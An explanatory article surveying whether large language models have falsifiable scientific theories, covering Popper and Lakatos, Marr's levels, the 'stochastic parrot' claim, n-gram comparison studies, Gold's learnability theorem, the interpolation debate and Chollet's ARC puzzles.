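# Are there falsifiable theories of how large language models work?

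## What would count as an explanation of a language model

Large language models are the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they are trained on very large bodies of text. Researchers disagree about whether anyone has a scientific theory of how they work. Michael Feldstein, a strategist at the education-technology consortium 1EdTech, argues in *Literally Nobody Understands AI. That's bad* (March 2026) that nobody has. He says the usual accounts are just phrases, such as that a model does "stochastic prediction", that it interpolates, that its abilities emerge, or, according to critics, that it is a "stochastic parrot" that only repeats word statistics. In his view, AI is still in a "pre-scientific phase" because none of these phrases predicts anything and no result could prove any of them wrong.

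An empty slogan may still have a testable theory behind it, so the complaint about phrases doesn't settle whether such theories exist. Feldstein also makes a wider claim, that no widely accepted theory of AI yields falsifiable predictions, meaning predictions that rule out some observable result. He doesn't consider this a disgrace, since people used fire long before they could explain it, but he worries about the practical consequences. In his experience, assistants lose track of who contributed what to a long collaboration and credit their own ideas to the user, though he gives no counts. Without a theory, nobody can tell a school when an AI tutor will make that mistake.

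### How a language model is built

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens and replaces each with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token from this distribution,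 adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The numbers that govern all this are the model's weights, or parameters. They start out random, and training sets them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model assigns probabilities to each next token of a huge collection of text, and the training software checks them against the token that actually came next. The penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The average penalty over N tokens is the loss:

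loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, a token that received a probability of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.69, and one that received 0.01 adds 4.6. Lower is better. After each batch of text the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights and went through 2 trillion tokens, according to Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*

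A pretrained model continues texts and does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses, on the ratings of human judges, and on problems that it has to reason through in writing before it answers. The weights stay fixed after that, but the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text, change from one text to the next.

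Anyone who has a model's file can read every weight and record every activation. For many leading models, only the company has the file (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, 2025), but its staff are not much better placed to explain the model. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers do know that the chips consist of simple logic gates, that the program is a fixed series of matrix multiplications, and that people wrote down the training objective. Nobody can work out from these facts what a given model will be able to do. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review quoted Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to OpenAI, as saying that even in hindsight it was hard to say why certain abilities had appeared when they did (*Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*).

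English allows trillions of three-word sequences, and Feldstein asks how a small model can skip almost all of them in less than a second. It can because it never lists sequences. It scores each entry in its vocabulary once per step, so with 50,000 entries a three-word sentence takes 150,000 scores. This procedure doesn't explain why the weights give high scores to grammatical and sensible continuations, or where they will fail to. Running the model would give a perfect prediction, but only for that model on that text. An explanation has to be much shorter than the model, and it has to predict what the model will do with prompts nobody has tried, or what a model of another size with other training data will do, before anyone runs it.

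### What a theory has to rule out

The demand that a theory make risky predictions comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Viennese philosopher of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces it to a contrast he noticed early on between Einstein's theory and those of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which seemed highly improbable given the physics of the day. Eddington's observations of 1919 could have refuted the theory, but they supported it. The theories of Freud and Adler seemed to Popper to fit whatever a patient did. He came to think that every scientific theory rules something out. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement that there are no perpetual motion machines. He also held that researchers must agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

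Popper may have been unfair to Freud in calling psychoanalysis untestable. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum found passages where Freud named the case that would refute him, such as a phobia in a patient whose sexual life was normal. Grünbaum thought psychoanalysis was testable but that the analysts' own suggestions had contaminated the clinical evidence. The claim that a language model "only interpolates" may likewise rule out a good deal in a paper that defines interpolation, even if it rules out nothing in a newspaper column.

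A failed prediction also rarely shows which idea was at fault. Newton's laws alone don't imply where Uranus will be tonight. Astronomers also need auxiliary assumptions about the masses and positions of the bodies that pull on it. If a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together imply an observation that does not occur, we can conclude only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. When Uranus strayed from its computed orbit, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws, dropped the assumption that no planet lay further out, and calculated where one had to be. Galle found Neptune there. Mercury also strayed from its computed orbit, but the fault that time lay with Newton's theory, which general relativity later replaced.

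Textbook statistics held that a model with too many parameters, or adjustable numbers, will overfit, meaning that it fits accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as certain models grew, their error on new examples rose and then fell again. Belkin looked for a new principle to explain this, and suggested that larger models are more likely to find a smooth curve through the data. In 2023 Alicia Curth of the University of Cambridge and her colleagues instead challenged the auxiliary assumption that the number of parameters is a good measure of a model's complexity. They argued that with a better measure, the textbook account may still hold. Both responses are reasonable, as MIT Technology Review's account of the dispute shows, and the original finding was not enough to establish which was right.

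So falsifiability seems too crude a test. Good theories often survive failed predictions, and a rule to drop every theory at its first failure would have made astronomers abandon Newton's laws. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), who taught alongside Popper at the London School of Economics, wrote that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted". He asked what would have happened if Galle had found nothing. Astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet, rather than Newton's laws.

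His answer was to judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). The theories in a programme share a hard core of central claims but differ in a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists may change to save the core. A programme is progressive if the changed versions predict facts that neither its rivals nor common opinion would suggest, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after the event. Proposing the new planet was a progressive change. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Its adherents had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society, and afterwards explained why it had come in Russia.

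Novel predictions are usually stronger evidence for a theory than retrodictions. A novel prediction concerns something nobody had observed when the theory implied it. A retrodiction derives a result that was already known, as general relativity did with the orbit of Mercury. It is usually weaker evidence because a theorist who knows the result can adjust the assumptions until they produce it.

A dispute about earlier models went through several rounds of such revision, which Keller and Eisenmann recount. To test whether children can keep track of another person's false belief, psychologists use stories in which, for example, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed such stories, for example by making the bag transparent so that no false belief arises, and found many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original and failed the altered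 version. Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests, but critics objected that the published stories were probably in its training text. Instead of dismissing Ullman's result, Pi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that many of the errors came from a different weakness, a failure to infer that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. If so, there should be fewer errors when the story says outright that the person can see the contents, and many of the errors did disappear. A sceptic can still object that the added sentence gives the answer away. But the revision led to a prediction that could have failed, and it left both sides with something further to test.

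### Laws, mechanisms and functions

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, asked in reply to Feldstein whether the definition of science might be at fault. He suggested that there may be no neat theories to find, and that understanding something may not require a causal story about it. He is right about causal stories, since scientists accept explanations that name no causes, and these can still rule out some possible results.

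An empirical law describes a regular relation between measured quantities without explaining why it holds. Kepler's laws, for example, describe how the planets move without mentioning forces. Newton identified the force but, as Ladyman and Nefdt observe, did not explain how gravity acts across space. Measurement can refute an empirical law, but such a law is a poor guide to causes. The best Earth-centred astronomy was accurate to several significant figures, even though the planets orbit the Sun.

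A mechanism consists of the parts of a system and the interactions by which they produce a given behaviour, such as the muscles, bones and feathers that work together in a bird's flight. Researchers test a proposed mechanism by intervening on the system. In a language model, they change activations or weights and observe how the output changes. If they disable the supposed part and the behaviour does not change, the account is wrong or at least incomplete, since the network may have another way to produce the same result.

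*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how-possibly explanations, which show how something could come about, and how-actually explanations, which identify what does bring it about. In 1971 Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The counters segregated even when each needed only about a third of its neighbours to be alike. Strong prejudice is therefore not necessary for segregation, but it may still be the cause in any real city. Similarly, researchers who train a tiny network to understand a large one have shown only how the large one could work until they check it.

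A functional explanation starts from the task that shaped a system. For example, aerodynamics helps explain the shape of a bird's wing, whatever the wing is made of. Language models suit this approach unusually well because developers specify the pretraining task as a formula, whereas biologists have to infer the pressures that shaped a wing. A functional explanation is wrong if the model does well where the task should make it fail, or fails where the task should make it do well.

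In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr sorted questions about information-processing systems into three levels, which Ku and colleagues apply to language models. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. Marr's example was a cash register. The order of the goods doesn't affect the total, which is a property of addition, so the machine has to compute addition. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the representations it uses; a register might add in decimal or in binary. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as wheels or circuits.

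Researchers can test claims at each level. Coherent probability judgments must satisfy P(A) + P(not A) − 1 = 0. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for such judgments and found that combinations that should equal zero deviated from it systematically, much as people's do. This refutes the simple claim that the model's stated probabilities follow the rules of probability. To study representations, another group asked GPT-3 how similar pairs of musical notes are. The ratings fell as the interval grew and rose again at the octave, so a helix fits them better than a straight line. At the implementation level, researchers replace activations at chosen places in the model and observe the effect on its behavior.

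Marr's levels fit neural networks awkwardly in places. Ku and colleagues concede that the line between procedure and implementation blurs there. Post-training also adds objectives beyond next-token prediction, so the formula for the next-token loss doesn't fully settle what the system computes. The levels still help resolve a common dispute. "It just predicts the next token" and "it has learned to add" can both be true of the same model, because the first describes its task and the second describes its procedure.

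In April 2026, Feldstein proposed his own theory in *An Explanation of AI that Could Be Wrong (Which is Good)*. The paper includes a first attempt at falsification, which Feldstein ran himself and reports that the theory passed. As Downes (2026) summarizes it, the theory holds that models learn rule-like systems such as language or chess by preserving the distinctions that help prediction in a given context and discarding the rest. Downes thinks this is broadly right but prefers the word "patterns" to "distinctions". No experiment can settle which word is better unless the choice changes an expected result. The theory makes a risky prediction when it names a distinction that a model should discard but that a rival theory implies the model will keep.

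### Five questions for any proposed explanation

1. What does it claim? "Models interpolate" could be about the training task, the learned procedure or the weights, and about pretrained models or finished assistants. The evidence needed differs in each case.

2. What does it forbid? Its defenders should be able to describe a result that they would count against it, and to say which auxiliary assumptions they would not fall back on afterwards.

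3. Did the prediction come before the result? Dates matter doubly with language models, because a published test can end up in the training text of the next model and spoil the test itself.

4. What do rivals predict? A success that every competing account also implies is no reason to prefer one of them.

5. How far does it reach? Much of the careful work concerns small networks or models that their makers have since replaced, and a theory that holds there may fail for larger systems with more post-training.

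## The claim that a model only repeats word statistics

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Most of the paper is about the harms of large models, such as the biases in their training text, and the phrase appears in a passage on why people find a model's output meaningful. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", because readers habitually guess at what a writer believes and intends, even when there is no writer. In their view, a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader. They describe the system as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, guided by probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

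People who say a model only repeats word statistics often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first, that developers train these models to predict words, is true by construction. The second is that counts of short word sequences would reproduce a model's output, which researchers can test. The third is that nothing could learn meaning from text alone, and whether that is true depends partly on how "meaning" is defined.

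The same passage of the paper contrasts older models, which predicted each word from about five preceding words or fewer, with newer ones that can stay on topic over paragraphs. The paper therefore does not make the crude form of the claim about short sequences.

### The octopus argument

The argument about meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. The paper defines "form" as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and "meaning" as the relation between an expression and the intent a speaker uses it to convey. That intent is usually about something outside language, as when someone says "Open the window!" and means a physical window. Training text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the text doesn't carry enough signal for a system to learn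 the relation.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in similar-looking exchanges and A reads meaning into it. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what a stick or a bear is, so the deception fails.

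Bender and Koller tried the emergency on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. It generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" In an appendix, they also had it complete "Three plus five equals", which it could not do, and they judged that no model trained purely on text could solve this problem.

The prediction about arithmetic failed within the year. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3, given a few worked examples in the prompt, solved every two-digit addition in their test and 80% of the three-digit ones. They also searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found 17. GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so the prediction applied to it.

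Current assistants also handle the bear example, but this is weaker evidence because the story is now famous and probably in their training text. Developers also train these assistants on human ratings and often on images, whereas Bender and Koller wrote about systems trained only to predict strings.

The central argument survives these results, though partly because it is hard to test. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", so a defender of the claim can say that any test a model passes was not sensitive enough. And if understanding is defined as recovering an intent that the training text leaves out, no behaviour could count against the argument. The further claim that language models have no internal model of the world is easier to test, because researchers can look inside the network, as they have done with models trained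 on records of board games.

### What the training task leaves open

Saying that a model is trained to predict the next word does not rule out any result, because that training could produce a table of word counts or a network that has learned the rules of chess.

Kelly (2026) makes the same point about the phrase "pattern matching" in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. He accepts that it fairly describes the training objective, but says it leaves out the system that training produced. He compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river has the branches it has. In terms of Marr's levels, the phrase describes the task but not the representations and procedures that carry it out. Kelly does grant that the training objective explains a good deal, including several kinds of error.

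Kelly proposes calling language models systems of "representational compression". In his account, training preserves statistical structure that recurs across many texts but loses the link between a particular statement and the evidence for it, so a model can produce something that looks like a reference but has no connection to a source. He presents this as a sketch of what a theory would need to explain, and so far it has some of the weakness he finds in "pattern matching". It would become testable if someone named a task that such a system must fail at, however large it is.

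### Predicting words from counts

The claim about short word sequences is much easier to pin down. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens. An n-gram model looks at the last n − 1 words and gives each possible next word the share of cases in which it came next in some body of text:

P(word | context) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)

Suppose the body of text consists of four sentences: "the dog chased the cat", "the dog chased the ball", "the cat chased the ball" and "the dog slept". The task is to continue "the cat chased the".

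| Context used | Times seen | dog | cat | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| chased the | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| cat chased the | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Longer contexts give sharper predictions but are based on less data. The last row gives "ball" a probability of 1 based on one sentence. The last two rows also give "chased the dog" a probability of zero, although it is good English. If the sentence began "the mouse chased the", the three-word context would have no count, because "mouse" never occurs in the text. The usual remedy is to back off, which means dropping the earliest words until the remaining ones occur in the text. Here that leaves "chased the".

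Feldstein uses the number of possible sequences to argue that "because statistics" can't explain how models work. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, he calculates 50,000³ as 1.25 trillion, then multiplies by three, one for each step, to get 3.75 trillion three-word sequences. The correct number is simply 50,000³, which is 125 trillion. Neither total is a problem for a language model, because it never enumerates whole sequences.

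A count table is harder to defend, because the one-billion-parameter model in his example has only one parameter for every 125,000 of those sequences, and most of the sequences never occur in any training text. His argument therefore works against the idea that a model stores a table with an entry for every sequence, but not against statistics in general. A network can use the same parameters for many sequences, so what it learns from sentences about dogs also changes its predictions about puppies.

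### How closely models follow the counts

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested how well counting predicts the next token when n has no upper limit. The software finds the longest stretch at the end of a prompt that also occurs in a body of text, and counts what follows it there. The text was 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of training text, with documents that overlapped the test material removed. On documents written by people, the method gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the figure rose above 75%.

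The 47% measures how well counts predict human writing, not how closely a language model follows counts. Another of their experiments bears more directly on the parrot claim. They averaged predictions from the counts with those of existing language models and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. For GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile itself, perplexity fell from 6.51 to 5.85. If GPT-J's predictions had already matched those from the counts, averaging the two would have changed nothing. However, the counts sometimes predict completely irrelevant tokens, and in preliminary experiments the mixture did not seem to help in writing longer texts and could even make them worse.

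*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, compared models' predictions with those of rules based on counts from the training text. Nguyen trained his own models so that he would have all of that text. One had 160 million parameters and learned from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Another had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from Wikipedia. The rules predict the next token from up to seven preceding tokens. A rule can keep a token, ignore it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything, which makes 378 rules. For each prediction on new text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's and checked whether both ranked the same token first. They did in 79% of cases on the stories and 68% on Wikipedia. In one story the next word after "Roxy loved to" was "climb", but the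 model and the best rule both put "play" first.

These rates overstate how well the rules predict the model, because Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction. One rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the model in 57% of cases on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia. Nguyen points out that enough rules would guarantee a match, since a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary would always contain the right one. He therefore also compared the rules' full sets of probabilities with the model's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance between the model and the best of the 378 rules was 0.27 on the stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, so even the best rule's probabilities often differed noticeably from the model's.

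He calls his result a description and not an explanation, because it can't be used to predict which rule will fit. He did find a partial guide by training five models on the same stories in different orders. Where their predictions agreed, some rule usually fitted well.

Any good predictor of English will put "time" after "once upon a", whether it has stored a count or learned something deeper. Rival theories therefore all predict a large overlap, so the 57% is not evidence that the model looks up n-grams. The other 43% is more informative because it refutes the claim that this one rule reproduces the model's first choices. It doesn't show that the model understands the stories, since longer matches, counts over classes of words, or chance differences between training runs could account for part of it.

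The overlap also changes during training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 copies of models with up to 12 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. They tried to predict the logarithm of the probability that each copy gave to a word, using only the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. At one point early in training, a weighted sum of these three measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model, so the parrot description is nearly right at that stage.

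Afterwards the fit got worse, though it stayed above half. It fell most in the largest models, during the same phase in which they began to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models had started to use more complex cues. The remaining fit also doesn't come from n-gram statistics alone, since part of it comes from similarity in meaning, which is not a count of word sequences.

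*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) makes the strictest comparison. If a network could represent any function, it would reach the lowest possible loss on its training text by giving each next token a probability equal to the fraction of times that token follows the full context in that text. A model that reached this minimum would therefore exactly repeat the statistics of its training text. Izzo tested how close training gets to this result in Pythia, a public series of models, using versions with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. He took about 84,000 strings from their training text, the Pile, with a balance of short and long, rare and common ones.

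For 20% of these strings, the match was almost perfect. The best matches were mostly boilerplate, such as a fragment of markup that occurs 6.4 million times and always continues the same way. Izzo deliberately included many more common strings than a random sample would contain, so the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary text.

The worst matches were mostly strings that occur only once or twice in the training text. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" appear once, so the counts give the next token a probability of 1. The 12-billion-parameter model gave that token almost no probability and spread the rest over many others. This was more sensible than repeating the training text, because one example is poor evidence of how a sentence usually continues.

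Scarce data can't explain all of the mismatch. A line of program code that is about to name a new variable occurs 14,151 times, with many different continuations, so the counts there are reliable. The distance between model and counts was still 0.79 on the same scale from 0 to 1. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) may help explain such cases. It found that transformers learn an n-gram model with arbitrary probabilities less well than plain counting does, although they can in principle represent any n-gram model. Chance in training is not the main cause of the mismatch either, at least in larger models. Izzo also looked at small Pythia models that researchers had trained several times from different random starts, and the larger of these were closer to one another than to the counts.

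The simple claim about counts is therefore false for the models that researchers have been able to check. These are all pretrained models that are small or several years old, because the tests need the training text and the makers of leading models don't publish theirs. The parrot may always have been a metaphor for richer statistics than these, but anyone defending that version would have to say which statistics, and what they rule out.

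### Learning a language without corrections

Feldstein has another argument against the claim that models only repeat word statistics. He writes that several proofs show a language can't be learned from positive examples alone (correct sentences, with none marked as wrong), and that language models do it anyway. He doesn't name the proofs, but the best known is in E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967).

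In Gold's setting, a learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time, and every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

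The proof uses a hostile teacher. Suppose the language might be the endless list "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, or any finite part of that list. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses that "a" is the whole language, which the learner must eventually do because it might be true. The teacher then adds "aa" and waits until the learner guesses the two-sentence language, then adds "aaa", and so on forever. The teacher eventually presents every sentence in the infinite language, but the learner never settles on a guess.

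The theorem is sound, but it applies to a harder task than a language model faces. The learner must identify the language exactly, whatever order the examples come in, including an order chosen to mislead it. The people who wrote a language model's training text weren't choosing their sentences to mislead anyone.

James Jay Horning's 1969 dissertation, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, showed that a learner can find the right grammar from positive examples alone if the examples come at random. Horning considered grammars that attach probabilities to their rules, and assumed that each sentence is drawn according to those probabilities. The learner weighs the possible grammars by how well they predict the sentences, so the absence of a form counts as evidence. If a grammar implies that a certain form turns up in one sentence out of 1,000, the chance of not meeting it in 10,000 sentences is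 about 1 in 22,000. A learner that has read 10,000 sentences without meeting the form therefore has good reason to drop that grammar.

In next-token training, a model similarly learns from the tokens that don't occur. The probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of the token that occurred lowers the total probability of the others.

Dana Angluin extended Horning's result to much broader classes of language in *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples* (1988). She also showed that the result depends on knowing something about how the sentences are drawn, because Gold's limits apply again if the probabilities can be anything. In *"Ideal learning" of natural language* (2007), Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi no longer required the learner to find an exact grammar. They showed that an ideal learner's expected prediction errors add up to a finite total, so its predictions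 become as good as they can be, but no computer could run that learner. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's hostile teacher in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) but changed the goal. Their learner only has to produce new, correct sentences, and they proved that this is possible for any list of infinite languages, even if the list never ends.

These results remove the impossibility Feldstein points to, but they don't answer his question. They concern idealised learners that compare whole languages, some of which could never run on a real machine. Training a language model instead adjusts a fixed number of weights in small steps, using a finite amount of text. None of the theorems shows that this procedure will find English grammar, or how much text it would need.

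## The claim that a model interpolates between its training examples

A model that doesn't repeat the counts in its training text might still only fill the gaps between its training examples. Interpolation means estimating a value between known ones. If a girl was 100 cm tall at four and 112 cm at six, a straight line between those heights puts her at about 106 cm at five. Extrapolation means estimating a value beyond the known ones, and extending the same line would put her at 196 cm at twenty.

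People who say that a language model "only interpolates" mean that it works between its training examples and fails outside them. For a single measurement, such as age, "between" has an obvious meaning. But language models work with vectors of thousands of numbers, and for these the claim can be plainly false or very hard to refute, depending on what "between" means.

Researchers also say that a model interpolates its training data when it reproduces every training example without error. This is a different sense of the word, because it describes how the model handles its training examples and doesn't specify what the model does with new ones.

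### Inside the training data

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a strict geometric definition. Each example is a point with one coordinate per measurement, so a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. A model interpolates if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) For nails in a flat board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, a point x lies in the hull of the training points x₁ to x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

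x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

A point lies outside the convex hull of the training examples if it is more extreme than all of them in even one direction. High-dimensional spaces have so many directions that this nearly always happens. A related reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary. The outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains 40% of its volume in 10 dimensions and 99.4% in 100 dimensions. Most new points therefore land close to the edge, where the training points leave wide gaps.

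Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points drawn evenly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it.

| Dimensions | Threshold for the number of samples |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 51 |
| 30 | about 1,100 |
| 50 | about 670,000 |
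| 100 | about 11 trillion |

The sample sizes in the first rows are not realistic, because the theorem describes what happens as d goes to infinity. In 10 dimensions, for example, it takes at least 11 points to form a solid shape. The growth matters more than these values, and between 10 and 100 dimensions the threshold rises by a factor of about 3.5 trillion.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard collections of images, because photographs are not distributed like random points in a ball. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they included more pixels, and was negligible long before they used whole images. Interpolation could still happen in the representation that a network learns rather than among raw pixels, so they repeated the test on the 512 numbers with which a trained network summarises each image. With 10 of these numbers,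 picked at random, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lay inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

The experiments didn't include language models, but the vectors in language models are much longer, so the result very probably carries over. The strict claim is therefore testable and false. Networks do well on new images even though almost none of those images lie between the training images in this sense.

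Any method applied to such data, even a straight-line fit, works outside the hull, so the refutation doesn't show that networks do anything clever. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also found every test image outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". If new examples lie outside the hull but not far from it, a critic can stop defining interpolation by the hull and still claim that models interpolate.

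### Between stored programs

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras programming library, holds that networks interpolate on a manifold, a curved surface that runs through the space of possible data. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a summary of a chapter from his textbook by its publisher, Manning, explains that real data cluster on such surfaces and that training finds a smooth approximation to them. Averaging two photographs of faces pixel by pixel produces a blurred double exposure. Moving along the surface of realistic faces would instead turn one face gradually into the other, with a plausible face at each step.

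The hull result doesn't count against this version. Suppose the training points lie on a circle at 0° and 10°, and the new point lies at 5°. The new point is between the others along the circle, but it is outside their hull, which is the straight line segment that joins them. Balestriero and colleagues found the same with a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. They took this to show that simple underlying structure doesn't bring new points into the hull, but it can equally show that the hull is the wrong measure of interpolation.

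Chollet adds that a language model's surface holds programs as well as facts. In a passage from his newsletter *Sparks in the Wind* (October 2023), quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), he compares a model to a database of millions of small programs and a prompt to a search query, and calls the database "continuous and interpolative". His later textbook chapter, *Future of AI* in *Deep Learning with Python*, uses the prompt "How do you sort a list in Python? Answer like a pirate". On his account, the model retrieves a fact about sorting and a program that changes the style of a text, then applies the program to the fact. Replacing "pirate" with "buccaneer" would point the model to a nearby place and produce a slightly different answer.

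Stored programs let a model handle small departures from its training text, which Chollet calls local generalisation. If Chollet is right that a model can't build a new program from parts, it will fail at any task that no stored program, or blend of neighbouring ones, can solve.

This version is much harder to test, because nobody has a list of the stored programs. In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained to Chollet, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*: "When they do deal with novelty, then you just call it interpolation." Chollet denied it, but some of his examples have this problem. For a few months after its release, he writes, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because it had memorised the trick question in which both weigh one kilo. Later models got it right, and he attributes that to staff who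 patch failing prompts one at a time. If he treats a wrong answer as evidence of memorisation and a right answer as evidence of a patch, neither can count against his claim.

### The puzzles Chollet built as a test

His better answer was a set of tasks that nobody could have stored. Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He designed each puzzle to be new, and to need only what he calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. The solver receives a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models receive the colours as digits. In this simple example of the format, 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

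```
Input              Output
0 3 3 3 0 0 0 0    0 3 3 3 0 0 0 0
0 3 0 3 0 3 3 0    0 3 4 3 0 3 3 0
0 3 3 3 0 3 0 0    0 3 3 3 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 3 3 0    0 0 0 0 0 3 3 0
```

The rule is to fill every closed outline with yellow and leave open ones alone. This one pair also fits "fill holes of a single cell" or "mark the middle of the shape on the left". A second pair with a larger hole somewhere else would rule out both. Most people see the answer at once, and a programmer could write the rule in a few lines.

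In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced a prize of over a million dollars for solving ARC. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5%. Chollet said that average people, recruited online, had scored about 85%. The best language-model entry, by Jack Cole, reached about 35%, but Cole trained his model on millions of generated puzzles and then trained it further on each test puzzle before it answered. Without the training on test puzzles, according to Chollet, such models got 1% or 2%.

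In his interview with Patel that month, Chollet called language models a "big interpolative memory" and said he was "pretty skeptical" that one would reach 80% within a year. He said that they failed because the puzzles were unfamiliar, not because the puzzles were difficult or the models had trouble reading the grids. As evidence, he said that models trained on some of the tasks could solve small variations of them. He would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to something truly new. But he would still count success as memorisation if a developer had trained the model on enough similar puzzles to overlap with the test.

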